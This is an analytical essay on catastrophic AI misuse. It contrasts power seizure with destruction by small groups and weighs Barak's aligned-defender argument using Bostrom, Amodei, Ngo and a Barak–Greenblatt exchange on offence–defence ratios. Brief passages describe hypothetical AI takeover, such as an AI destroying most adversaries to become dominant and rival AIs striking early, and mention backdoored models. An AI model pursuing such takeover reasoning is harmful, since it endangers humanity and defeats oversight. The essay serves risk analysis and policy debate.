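# AI misuse that destroys without taking control: the argument from aligned defenders and the published risk estimates

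## Two ways misuse could end: lasting control or irreversible destruction

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause serious harm. Writers on AI risk usually distinguish it from misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control over humanity. Either might do damage that humanity could never repair. Some people worry less about misuse because the governments, companies and health agencies trying to stop misusers would have AI that is as good or better and that does what they ask. The claim that these aligned defenders would win is the aligned-defender argument. How reassuring the argument is depends on what the misuser has to achieve, which varies widely between misusers.

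A group of army officers gains control of the AI systems that run their country's drones, intelligence service and broadcasters. They arrest the cabinet, use the systems to find anyone organising against them, and spend heavily on weapons no rival can match. Fifteen years later they dictate terms to every other government, and nobody can remove them.

A sect of thirty people believes that humanity should end. With help from AI, its members release an engineered pathogen. They die in the early weeks of the pandemic, as they expected, and the disease keeps spreading.

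The officers have achieved domination: they gained control over the rest of the world and they keep it. The sect has brought about destruction without domination, an irreversible catastrophe that leaves nobody in lasting control, the misuser included. (Whether a pandemic really could be irreversible is a hard question of its own. The story simply assumes it.)

### Three forms of existential catastrophe

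Harm on this scale is usually called existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes by the outcome that gets locked in: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form". In an interview with Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gave examples of the two outcomes that leave people alive. A disaster might ruin the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime might gain global power and hold everyone in "a world in chains".

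The officers' victory leads most directly to dystopia. The outcome might be less severe, since a regime that collapses after forty years would do terrible harm without ending humanity's chance of a good future. It might also be worse, because rulers with that much power could later decide to kill everyone. If the sect's pandemic is an existential catastrophe, it leads to extinction or unrecoverable collapse. If most people survive and rebuild, it is a global catastrophe, a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover, though authors set different thresholds for what counts as one.

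Other definitions of existential catastrophe draw the boundary differently from Ord's. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses four broad approaches, one of which counts only human extinction. Under that definition, the sect could cause an existential catastrophe, but the officers could not do so, however long they ruled, unless they went on to exterminate their subjects. A single figure for the chance of existential catastrophe from misuse could therefore include or exclude the officers, depending on a definition that the reader may never see.

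### What each outcome demands of the misuser

The officers need a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes how people who expect such a lead think it would arise. AI would take over AI research, so whoever was slightly ahead would pull further ahead. The leader would use the better AI to build better weapons, until it could disable every opponent's defences with few resources and little risk to itself. It would then have to maintain "an unassailable world order". Even the winner might be overthrown from within, in what the paper calls "snap coups". For example, an engineer with a hidden backdoor could take the whole system from the people who built it.

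The officers can fail at any of those steps, none of which the sect needs to take. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* says in passing that domination "may be a much higher bar" than destruction or the threat of it, perhaps because the dominator has to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, called the lower bar a major strategic advantage, which he defined as enough of an edge to threaten human society with catastrophe. By catastrophe he meant serious harm worldwide, with at least ten million people dead. Sotala had AI systems in mind, but his definition doesn't require the attacker to be one. He pointed out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. He also noted that how much offensive biological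 capability counts as dangerous depends on how good the world's biological defences are.

Ten million deaths, Sotala's threshold, would be horrific but far short of extinction. The sect in the story has to do something much harder than reach that threshold, and killing or permanently ruining all of humanity might turn out to be harder than ruling it. But destruction clearly doesn't require a lead over anyone or a plan for what comes afterward.

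| | Domination | Destruction without domination |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To rule everyone else | Mass death or the end of civilisation, or some other goal pursued at that price |
| Threshold of success | A decisive strategic advantage over all rivals | Damage from which humanity cannot recover, with no need to be stronger than anyone |
| Need to survive | Yes, for the ruler or a chosen successor | None |
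| Need to hold on afterwards | Yes, indefinitely, against rivals, subjects and insiders | None |
| Number of actors able to try | Few: leading states, AI companies, people inside them | Few so far; perhaps very many if AI supplies the missing skill |

The bottom row is the least certain, because it rests on a forecast about what AI will do for unskilled people. The author who states that forecast most fully also distinguishes the two outcomes most sharply.

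### Who draws the line

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He lists five things a national security adviser should fear, two of which are kinds of misuse. In "misuse for destruction", the newcomers are mercenaries, and terrorists or other rogue actors get hold of some of them. In "misuse for seizing power", a dictator or a rogue company owns the whole population and uses it to gain dominant power over the world.

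The two lists of suspects hardly overlap. For destruction Amodei worries about individuals and small organisations. Ability and motive, he argues, have so far tended to exclude each other: a person who could release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill at random lacks the skill and the discipline. A capable AI model could lend him both. Amodei raises an objection to his own argument, which is that such people may not want this kind of weapon. It could well infect the user, it is hard to aim, and the work would take months of patience. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since the motive has to appear only once. (Bostrom's term for the few who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves is the apocalyptic residual.)

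Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors that might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, non-democratic countries that host large datacentres, and AI companies like his own. These actors start with access to a great deal of AI. He adds that AI tools need few people to run them, so a handful of officials might one day operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. AI therefore reduces the number of people needed to seize power, but it does much less to expand the range of people who could attempt it.

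The essay came out on 26 January 2026, and a day later Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies show why the division is useful. To guard against destruction, Amodei wants filters on AI models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. To guard against seizures of power, he wants to deny China advanced chips, arm democracies with AI while limiting what they may do with it at home, and monitor AI companies closely. These remedies are not interchangeable, since screening DNA orders would not have slowed the officers down and a chip embargo does little about a sect that rents its AI.

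Several other authors make the same distinction under different names. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss highly destructive technologies and power-concentrating mechanisms under separate headings, and treat both as distinct from AI takeover. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, that very capable AI creates five distinct problems. NSI's summary of his remarks, under the same title (2025), lists "wonder weapons" and systemic shifts of power separately from nonexperts gaining the means to build weapons of mass destruction.

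A finer division comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case futures. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, covers existential risks that arise from human decisions about AI and leaves out those that arise from AI acting against its operators. He then sorts by outcome. If humans go extinct through weapons in an AI-driven war, the case belongs under war. If the weapons did their work in some other setting, such as terrorism, it belongs under decay, a category that also holds slow failures like collapsing infrastructure. If people survive under a permanent and visibly horrible social order, it belongs under totalitarianism. (A permanent order that only looks acceptable goes into a fourth category, which Martin mostly sets aside.)

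Martin's scheme would place the officers under totalitarianism and the sect under decay, alongside mass unemployment and misinformation. A deliberate mass killing fits poorly in that category, and Martin partly concedes this when he writes that weapons proliferation is the exception within decay and shares many features with war. His scheme also has no obvious place for Ord's foragers, who are neither extinct nor living under a stable regime.

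Martin and Amodei disagree about which danger is greater. Martin thinks war is the biggest threat, with mass terrorism perhaps comparable, and rates totalitarian takeover as fairly implausible because totalitarian states have been rare in history. Amodei worries "likely substantially more" about seizures of power than about destruction by small groups. Neither ranking is well supported. Martin says his scores reflect initial intuition, and Amodei argues from what AI could make possible, without estimating the probability of either danger.

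### Who does not

Google DeepMind's safety researchers treat misuse as a single category. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define it as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. They define misalignment as the AI knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They separate these areas by who has bad intentions because they want to group risks that call for the same countermeasures. This makes sense for a developer. Securing the model against theft, training it to refuse, monitoring its users and restricting access would hinder both the officers and the sect, as long as both seek access to the model as customers or by stealing it.

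But the officers might own the AI, or the developer might be the one seizing power. The definition wouldn't cover either case, because nobody would be acting against the developer's intent. It therefore fits the sect much better than it fits the most likely candidates for domination. Shah and colleagues do say that their areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it escape.

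Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, would go further and drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that as AI changes from a tool to an agent, misusing it comes to mean telling it to carry out a task on its own. An AI given a bad instruction then behaves like an AI with a bad goal in everything except "the very first bit". The technical work also overlaps. Detecting whether a model has hidden aims resembles detecting whether someone has planted a secret trigger in it, and monitoring users requires much the same tools as monitoring the AI.

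In place of the old pair, Ngo proposes the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. The term can be applied without settling which members are in charge. It fits the officers but not the sect, which isn't trying to grab power. Although Ngo counts terrorist groups among his coalitions, his definition leaves out terrorists who want only destruction.

Ngo is more persuasive on who the attackers are. He observes that people discuss bioweapons as a problem of terrorists with openly released AI, yet states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. Restricting access to AI is the natural policy against terrorists, but a state will have the AI anyway, so open release might help the defence more than the attack. He therefore wants to sort coalitions by size, with fear of decentralised AI at the small end and fear of centralised AI at the large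 end. This is close to Amodei's division but doesn't match it, because a large state bioweapons programme can still end in destruction that leaves nobody in control.

### Cases that cross the line

Real attempts may not fit in one column of the table. An extortionist, for instance, threatens destruction but would rather not carry it out. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe such a case in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. A robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens and keeps a private vaccine to protect its staff and to use in bargaining. The bargaining fails, and most of humanity dies within months. They classify the case by intent and count it as intentional even though the company never meant to kill everyone, much as the law treats the deaths of bystanders in a planned murder. Classified by outcome, it is destruction without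 domination. The extortionist needs only the means of destruction, as the sect does, but he must survive, as the officers must, and keep his victims frightened for as long as he wants them to obey.

War between states is harder to classify. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by Bostrom, lists arms races in which striking first gives a decisive advantage separately from tools that let almost anyone kill millions. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, governments build red lines into automated drone fleets. One border violation sets off a response that crosses the next red line, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak to their own citizens. Martin's "60 Second War", which begins over Taiwan, ends with an Earth that may be uninhabitable. In the interview with Fitch, Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential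 risk. Such a war counts as misuse because people deliberately use AI to do serious harm. But it is hard to divide the two sides into misusers and defenders, because both governments may have excellent, obedient AI and each regards itself as the defender.

A bid for power can also fail and still ruin the world. Sotala explains why an attacker might move before it is ready. If two AI systems are each preparing to take over, each has a reason to strike early, even with slim chances, because waiting gives the other time to strike first. The result could be a failed takeover that kills hundreds of millions of people. The same reasoning would apply to a general who suspects a rival of planning a coup. His opponents could keep him from taking power and still be too late to prevent mass deaths.

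Other attackers might use destruction to gain control, for example by releasing a disease after vaccinating their followers and then governing the survivors. Everything the table lists under domination applies to them, and they must also limit the damage. Their plan ends in domination if the vaccine works and they keep power, but in destruction without domination if the vaccine fails. A forecaster who classifies catastrophes by outcome will put these two results in different categories, even though the plan was the same.

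Fear of destruction can also lead to control. In a scenario Martin calls "Freedom in Security", Western countries form an alliance in 2035 to guard against rogue AI and terrorists with AI-made weapons. The threat is real, and the alliance introduces surveillance that is meant to be temporary. The surveillance becomes permanent, and the alliance gradually becomes totalitarian, although none of its founders wanted that.

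## Why an argument that answers takeover may not answer destruction

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made the aligned-defender argument in his January 2025 essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. The argument appears under the heading "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence" (a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person), but he also meant it to cover people who misuse AI. Earlier in the essay, he grants that someone could order an obedient AI to do as much harm as possible, and he refers readers worried about this to the same argument.

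His example is North Korea. Kim Jong Un has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and probably chemical and biological weapons too. Two hundred years ago that arsenal might have let him rule the world, whereas today he rules a poor and isolated country. The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The damage that a hostile actor can do depends on its "relative power, not its absolute power".
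2. AI makes attackers more effective, but it makes defenders more effective too.
3. Defenders have more resources than attackers. Societies already spend more on policing, defence and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. The same can hold for AI, which Barak measures roughly by computing power, or compute.
4. For very large attacks, the cost may rise faster than the damage. Killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones.
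5. So as long as defenders keep their lead, the present balance should survive, and wiping out humanity will remain extremely hard.

Barak doesn't offer this as a guarantee, and he accepts that a hostile superintelligence could do massive harm. In a later essay, *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, he supposes that researchers have learned to build AI that reliably follows instructions, and asks what dangers remain. One is that some AIs would obey bad people. He thinks the world could cope with this if two conditions are met. The "vast majority" of the compute that runs AI must serve "responsible actors", and since he doesn't treat that as enough by itself, people must also work to tilt the balance between offence and defence towards the defender.

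### Winning a contest and passing a threshold

The argument works best against people like the officers who wanted to rule the world, because their drones would have to defeat other drones. If other governments have more and better AI, they can build better drones and uncover the officers' agents, and the officers lose. Amodei agrees that only comparably powerful AI could counter AI-run armies and propaganda, so that the outcome depends on the balance of power. He worries that the balance won't last, since the leader in AI may get too far ahead for others to catch up.

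The officers start by capturing the AI that their country relied on for its defence, so the "responsible actors" in Barak's first condition immediately lose their compute. The argument from aligned defenders then holds only if somebody else has powerful AI that the officers don't control.

The thirty members of the sect need only AI good enough to help them produce a disease that spreads on its own and kills on the scale they want, even if the health ministry has better AI. Having a thousand times more compute helps the ministry only if it can use that compute to reduce infections. A stronger government can counter the officers by building any weapon they design in larger numbers, but it gains nothing by copying the sect, because a second plague would not stop the first.

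The sect could also succeed with less reliable AI than would-be rulers need. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a misuse catastrophe mainly as domination. Would-be rulers need AI that keeps following their wishes through a long plan, even as those wishes change. Yet the paper also notes that partial alignment might allow "single instances of misuse" that are catastrophic. For the sect, an AI that obeyed for six months and carried out the destruction would be enough, even if it then stopped obeying.

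However, defenders can move the threshold. Barak pictures the relation between an attacker's effort and the resulting damage as an S-shaped curve. A stronger defence stretches the curve, so the same damage takes more effort. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes the related point that whether something can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can fight it. Vaccines and cleaner air would therefore make the sect's task harder. The offence–defence ratio, meaning how much defensive effort it takes to cancel one unit of attacking effort, is disputed. Whatever the ratio, somebody has to put the vaccines and air filters in place, and compute adds no protection if it is used for other work instead of designing them.

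This weakens the premise about resources. Barak divides compute among attackers, defenders and neutral users who are making money. His first condition counts the neutral share as safe if its owners are responsible, but an AI that writes advertising copy does not help detect an outbreak. Nielsen observes that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply. Defenders also face legal limits that attackers ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a July 2025 analysis, points out that a police AI could act only after someone broke a law, and only on its own state's territory. The analysis also lists some advantages for defenders, such as legal funding, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

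AI helps both attackers and defenders, but it may not help them equally, as Barak acknowledges. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of protein research, where even a very capable model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one. It adds that when AI performance in a field nears a ceiling, defenders can no longer count on outperforming attackers. The outcome then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is limited evidence, and the report treats how to steer the balance as an open question.

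Disease is also the hardest case for the premise that more destructive attacks are much harder to carry out. With guns or bombs, killing more people at once usually takes more weapons and more accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan. A contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker. It could still be very hard to obtain a pathogen that is deadly and contagious enough, in which case the main difficulty comes at the start. But much of that difficulty is in acquiring skill and knowledge, which Amodei expects AI to supply.

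### Deterrence and delay

Barak doubts that intelligence is what attackers usually lack. He thinks that in large attacks such as Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the defender often could have used more of it. Attackers who had calculated better might not have attacked, because the attacks mostly failed to advance their aims. That reasoning fits the officers, who want to be alive and in power afterwards. Other governments can deter them by threatening to retaliate, and a good forecast of how the coup will end might dissuade them. The sect's members expect to die, so threats of retaliation would not deter them, and better forecasts would only help them kill more people.

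Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who want to destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. He concludes that deterrence would fail against them even if the police were certain to catch every one. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, or over 8,000 people worldwide. That is a guess, and many of them may never act on the wish. As evidence that some would, he cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

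Bostrom suggests that halving the size of the residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one willing attacker, a hundred, or many thousands. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over several powers of ten, halving the number of attackers moves it only 0.3 along the scale, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is roughly 0.3. That is 10% of a scale covering three powers of ten, and 5% of one covering six.

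Defenders may also act too late. Delay helps the officers, but a resistance that organises in the third year of their rule might still bring them down. In a pandemic, delay could be decisive, because even a defender with overwhelming compute might design an excellent vaccine only after the population has caught the disease. Amodei points out that pathogens spread by themselves, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they do so extremely fast, he expects much of the damage to come before any response is possible. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence could keep up if people invest in it. Shah and colleagues add that defensive institutions usually take time to adapt to misuse, so a fast-developing technology upsets whatever balance they have reached.

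### Easy nukes and easy plagues

Bostrom explores the same problem by imagining that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments would have tried to suppress the discovery, but sooner or later it would have leaked or someone else would have made it. Many people could then have built a bomb, and a few would have used one out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

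He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. The definition assumes that states keep roughly their present, limited ability to police their citizens and cooperate with each other. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so a Type-1 vulnerability doesn't by itself imply an existential catastrophe.

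Bostrom then compares two milder cases. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism becomes much more dangerous, but most cities probably survive, and he doubts that this would count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team can produce, in a year, a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. He expects that civilisation would then fall within a few years.

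The two teams have the same size, skill and time. The aligned-defender argument applies well to the bomb-makers, because defenders who stop most such teams save most cities. But defenders have to stop every team that is making the pathogen.

Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology is possible. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after Bostrom's paper. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage, though many people say they are. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found in 2018 that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

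These are good reasons to distrust talk of a steady rise. They are weaker evidence about future inventions, since a Type-1 technology might appear as a sudden jump. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces, knew a great deal about explosives and was sure the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen also calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. If the world is friendly enough, the sect will fail whether or not the health ministry has better AI. People who are calm about destruction may therefore be relying more on a belief about what technology allows than on the strength of the defenders.

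### Twenty attempts

Stopping every group that attempts a catastrophe is much harder than stopping most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups try and that defenders have an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that they stop all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one group succeeds is about 18%. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each group, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 2%.

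The calculation ends there for destruction, but a would-be ruler also has to stay in power. If a new regime faces a 5% chance of overthrow each year, its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which reduces the 18% to about 7%.

| Chance of stopping each attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success that also lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 0.7% |

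The difference between the two outcomes depends heavily on how easy it is to overthrow the regime. Amodei fears that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would make autocracies very hard to remove. If the yearly chance of overthrow were 1%, the 7% in the table would rise to about 15%, and the need to hold on to power would give the world little protection.

The risk also rises with the number of attempts. If 80 groups tried instead of 20, and defenders still had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 55%. To keep the total risk at 1%, defenders would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each attempt if there were 20, and a 99.999% chance if there were a thousand.

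All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, but defenders learn from earlier attempts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that more attacks give defenders more chances to discover the attackers and trace their tools, and that failed attacks can reveal an attacker's intentions and infrastructure. If every failed attempt halves the next group's chance of success, starting from 1%, the total risk stays below about 2% however many groups try. If the chance halves only after every five failures, the risk over 20 attempts is about 9%.

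Defenders can learn from failed attempts only if the early attempts fail. Attackers can also learn, and several groups acting at once would leave defenders no time to improve.

Attempts may also succeed or fail together. If a defence has a 1% chance of containing a blind spot that lets every group through, and otherwise stops everyone, each group still has a 99% chance of failing. But the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is now 1% instead of 18%, because the later attempts add nothing to the risk of the first. The simple calculation can therefore exaggerate the danger considerably.

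### Stopping the attempt before release

Replying to Bostrom, Barak rejects the idea that technology will devastate civilisation by default, and his argument doesn't require defenders to outfight anyone. He argues that as long as aligned superintelligent AIs dominate the unaligned ones, they will discover any dangerous technology first, "allowing time to prepare". If there is a cheap new way to enrich uranium, for example, the defenders' AI will find it before the terrorists' AI does. He also thinks that Bostrom, writing in 2019, underrated governments, which mobilised quickly and enforced harsh restrictions on their citizens during the COVID-19 pandemic.

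Barak's essay also explains how defenders might catch the people as well as the technology. He compares an AI that refuses dangerous requests to a lock, and a system that detects them to a burglar alarm, and he thinks the alarm matters more. A determined attacker who is refused will look for help elsewhere, and needs only one answer. If the company running the AI watches for suspicious use and investigates it, the attacker has to escape notice with every query.

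Detection therefore reverses the earlier arithmetic, because a plot that takes months has many steps and defenders need to notice only one. If a plot had 30 steps and each carried a 10% chance of discovery, defenders would catch about 96% of such plots. With 50 steps, they would catch about 99.5%. These numbers are also invented, and they again assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a group careful enough to hide one step will probably hide the next.

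Prevention avoids the problems with both deterrence and delay. If police arrest the sect in the fourth month of its work, they don't need to deter its members, and nobody needs a vaccine. Bostrom agrees that prevention can work, and thinks a state that made full use of existing surveillance technology could protect itself against a considerable range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. He and Barak disagree about how much would have to change. Barak expects something like today's balance to survive, while Bostrom thinks a general solution would need far more effective policing than any that exists now, whatever its drawbacks.

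So the aligned-defender argument can reach destruction, provided that defenders use their greater strength to look further ahead and watch more closely.

### What prevention needs

Aligned AI has to find the danger early enough for people to act on the discovery. Barak's own example shows how slowly they may act. Experts knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used method of checking computer data, had weaknesses. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. Bostrom imagines a case in which governments might have only days or hours to act, after a laboratory publishes a result and a blogger explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction.

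The pandemic is weak evidence that governments would impose strong restrictions because an AI warned them about something that had never happened. Most pandemic restrictions came after the virus had begun to spread, which shows that governments can react forcefully to a visible disaster. Bostrom suspects that without spectacular early disasters, the will to take strong preventive measures may never appear.

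Protective technology may also be impossible for some dangers. Defenders who find such a danger first would have no vaccine or shield to build, so they would have to rely entirely on stopping people from causing the harm.

Defenders must search for dangers without arming the attackers. In Bostrom's story, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and each explanation spreads the secret. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak similarly warns against developing offensive technology, because the details may leak and a weapon's existence alone shows rivals that they could build one. Defensive tools can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of vulnerability-finding software, which attackers can use as easily as defenders can. A defender far ahead in research might even make a crucial discovery that the sect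 could never have made itself.

Monitoring also has to cover everyone who could attempt an attack. A company can monitor the AI it runs for customers, but not a model that the sect has downloaded and runs on its own machines. Bostrom says that if a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to stop its own citizens. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states the general problem as a "single domain theorem", which says that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in one domain and that domain is enough for takeover. The analysis is about AI takeover, but the reasoning fits the sect at least as well, since strong cyberdefences would not stop its disease.

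Finally, people have to let the defensive AI act. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, lists a lack of human trust among the reasons well-behaved AI might fail to stop out-of-control AI, along with limited resources and an advantage for offence. He doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would be enough, and considers extreme measures such as forcibly preventing anyone from building such systems. He is writing about AI that has escaped control, but trust would be just as much of a problem with human attackers, because a government would have to decide how far to act on an AI's suspicion of people who had not yet harmed anyone.

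Too much trust could lead to the permanent surveillance in Martin's "Freedom in Security" scenario. Barak counts a surveillance state among the dangers that would remain even with perfectly obedient AI, partly because such AI would never leak to the press, unlike a troubled official, who might. If the officers' country had built a surveillance system to stop the sect, the officers could have used it on the day of their coup.

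## How much defence one attacker requires

Defenders with far more AI than their attackers could still lose if the offence–defence ratio were so high that each attacker required a great many defenders. In 2025 Barak discussed how high the ratio might be with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the comments under *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*.

### Fifty attackers and five thousand defenders

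Greenblatt responded to Barak's claim that wiping out humanity would remain extremely hard by raising the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. He guessed that about 50 experts trying to do as much damage as possible could in principle make them if they had ten years and plenty of money and nobody stopped them, and that most of humanity would then probably die. He thought superhuman AI could shorten the work. He chose this example because it was the clearest public one, and he suspected that easier routes to a similar disaster existed.

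Barak replied that the ratio "is not infinite". If 50 biologists try to cause as much damage as possible and 5,000 try to foresee and prepare for whatever the 50 might do, he thought the defenders would "have a good shot". In an extreme case, governments could also keep people at home for weeks or months and hand out gas masks while researchers looked for a solution.

Greenblatt agreed that the ratio was finite but thought it could be very large. For an attack that kills 90% of people, he thought it was probably more than 10 to 1, and plausibly much more than 100 to 1 during "some intermediate period of technological development". Against mirror bacteria designed as a weapon, he thought it might take more than 5,000 experts just to keep deaths below 30%. Keeping people at home would not help much in that case and might make things worse.

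He was more hopeful about the long run, and guessed that defence is not at a substantial disadvantage once technology reaches its limits. But the defence might be extremely burdensome. Everyone might have to live inside the equivalent of a maximum-containment laboratory or give up their biological body.

All these figures are guesses. Barak said he was no expert in biology, and Greenblatt works on AI. The importance of a 100 to 1 ratio also depends on how much compute the attacker has. If AI turns compute into expertise at the same rate for everyone, defenders would need a ten-thousandth of the world's compute to stop a sect with a millionth of it, and they could easily spare that much. They would need twice the world's compute to stop a state with 2% of it.

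So even Greenblatt's higher figure doesn't defeat the aligned-defender argument when the attackers are small groups, unless defenders don't do the work or extra compute doesn't add protection. Barak himself raised the second possibility, saying he wasn't sure that intelligence was the bottleneck for either side. For example, five thousand experts might design a vaccine in days but then wait months for factories to make it.

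### Killing 90% and killing 99%

The two men also disagreed about how steeply the attacker's effort rises with the number of deaths. Barak thought killing 99% of the population was probably at least ten times as hard as killing 90%, while Greenblatt thought it was closer to twice as hard.

This difference grows quickly as the share of people killed approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 99% leaves a tenth as many survivors. For illustration, assume that each further tenfold cut in survivors multiplies the effort by the same factor, and that 5,000 defenders can only just hold off 50 attackers who aim to kill 90%. The numbers below show how many attackers it would take to get past the same defenders.

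| Share killed | Survivors out of 8 billion | Attackers needed if each step is 10 times as hard | Attackers needed if each step is twice as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | 80 million | 500 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 5,000 | 200 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 50,000 | 400 |

Killing people down to the last survivor would take about 800 million times the effort of killing 90% with Barak's factor, and about 480 times with Greenblatt's. Neither thinks the factor stays constant, but the gap shows why Barak regards extinction as nearly out of reach and Greenblatt doesn't.

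Barak's evidence for a steep curve was the difficulty of very large terrorist attacks. Greenblatt doubted that the record of past attacks shows this difficulty. Terrorists may see little extra benefit in killing more people, so it is hard to tell from the record whether very large attacks are rare because they are difficult or because few people want to carry them out.

A steep curve would also protect people against only the very worst outcomes. Greenblatt remarked that few people would be comforted to hear that the attacker will probably lose after killing 90% of humanity. Barak agreed that this was not very reassuring and said he had only meant to explain why he expects an S-shaped curve.

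### When the survivor takes over

Greenblatt had another reason to expect the last steps to be easier than Barak thought. Once few enough people remain, an attacker with modest resources can outgrow them. In his example, an AI controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its adversaries. The survivors hold about 0.05% of the original total, so the AI becomes dominant, with twice as much as everyone else combined. It can then build faster than they can and, with decent probability, destroy them later.

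An attacker who destroys more can start with a smaller share of the world's resources. If he loses nothing and destroys 90% of what everyone else has, he ends up with more than everyone else combined as long as he started with more than about 9%. If he destroys 99%, he needs about 1%.

Greenblatt was writing about AI, but a human attacker could do the same if he had a safe refuge and machines to work for him. The robotics company in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, which has a private vaccine, comes close to meeting these conditions. The sect could not do the same because its members would be dead.

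The calculation also assumes that killing people destroys their resources, but a disease would leave factories, datacentres and drones intact. If the surviving 1% of humanity could use AI to run them, the survivors might keep most of humanity's economic power, and the attacker would not pull ahead.

### Why the ratio changes

Barak and Greenblatt both assumed that the ratio varies with circumstances. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out how it varies when both sides invest more. They define the balance as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would bring the attacker a given level of success, and they let this ratio change as the defender invests more. In older definitions the ratio was fixed, so if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million.

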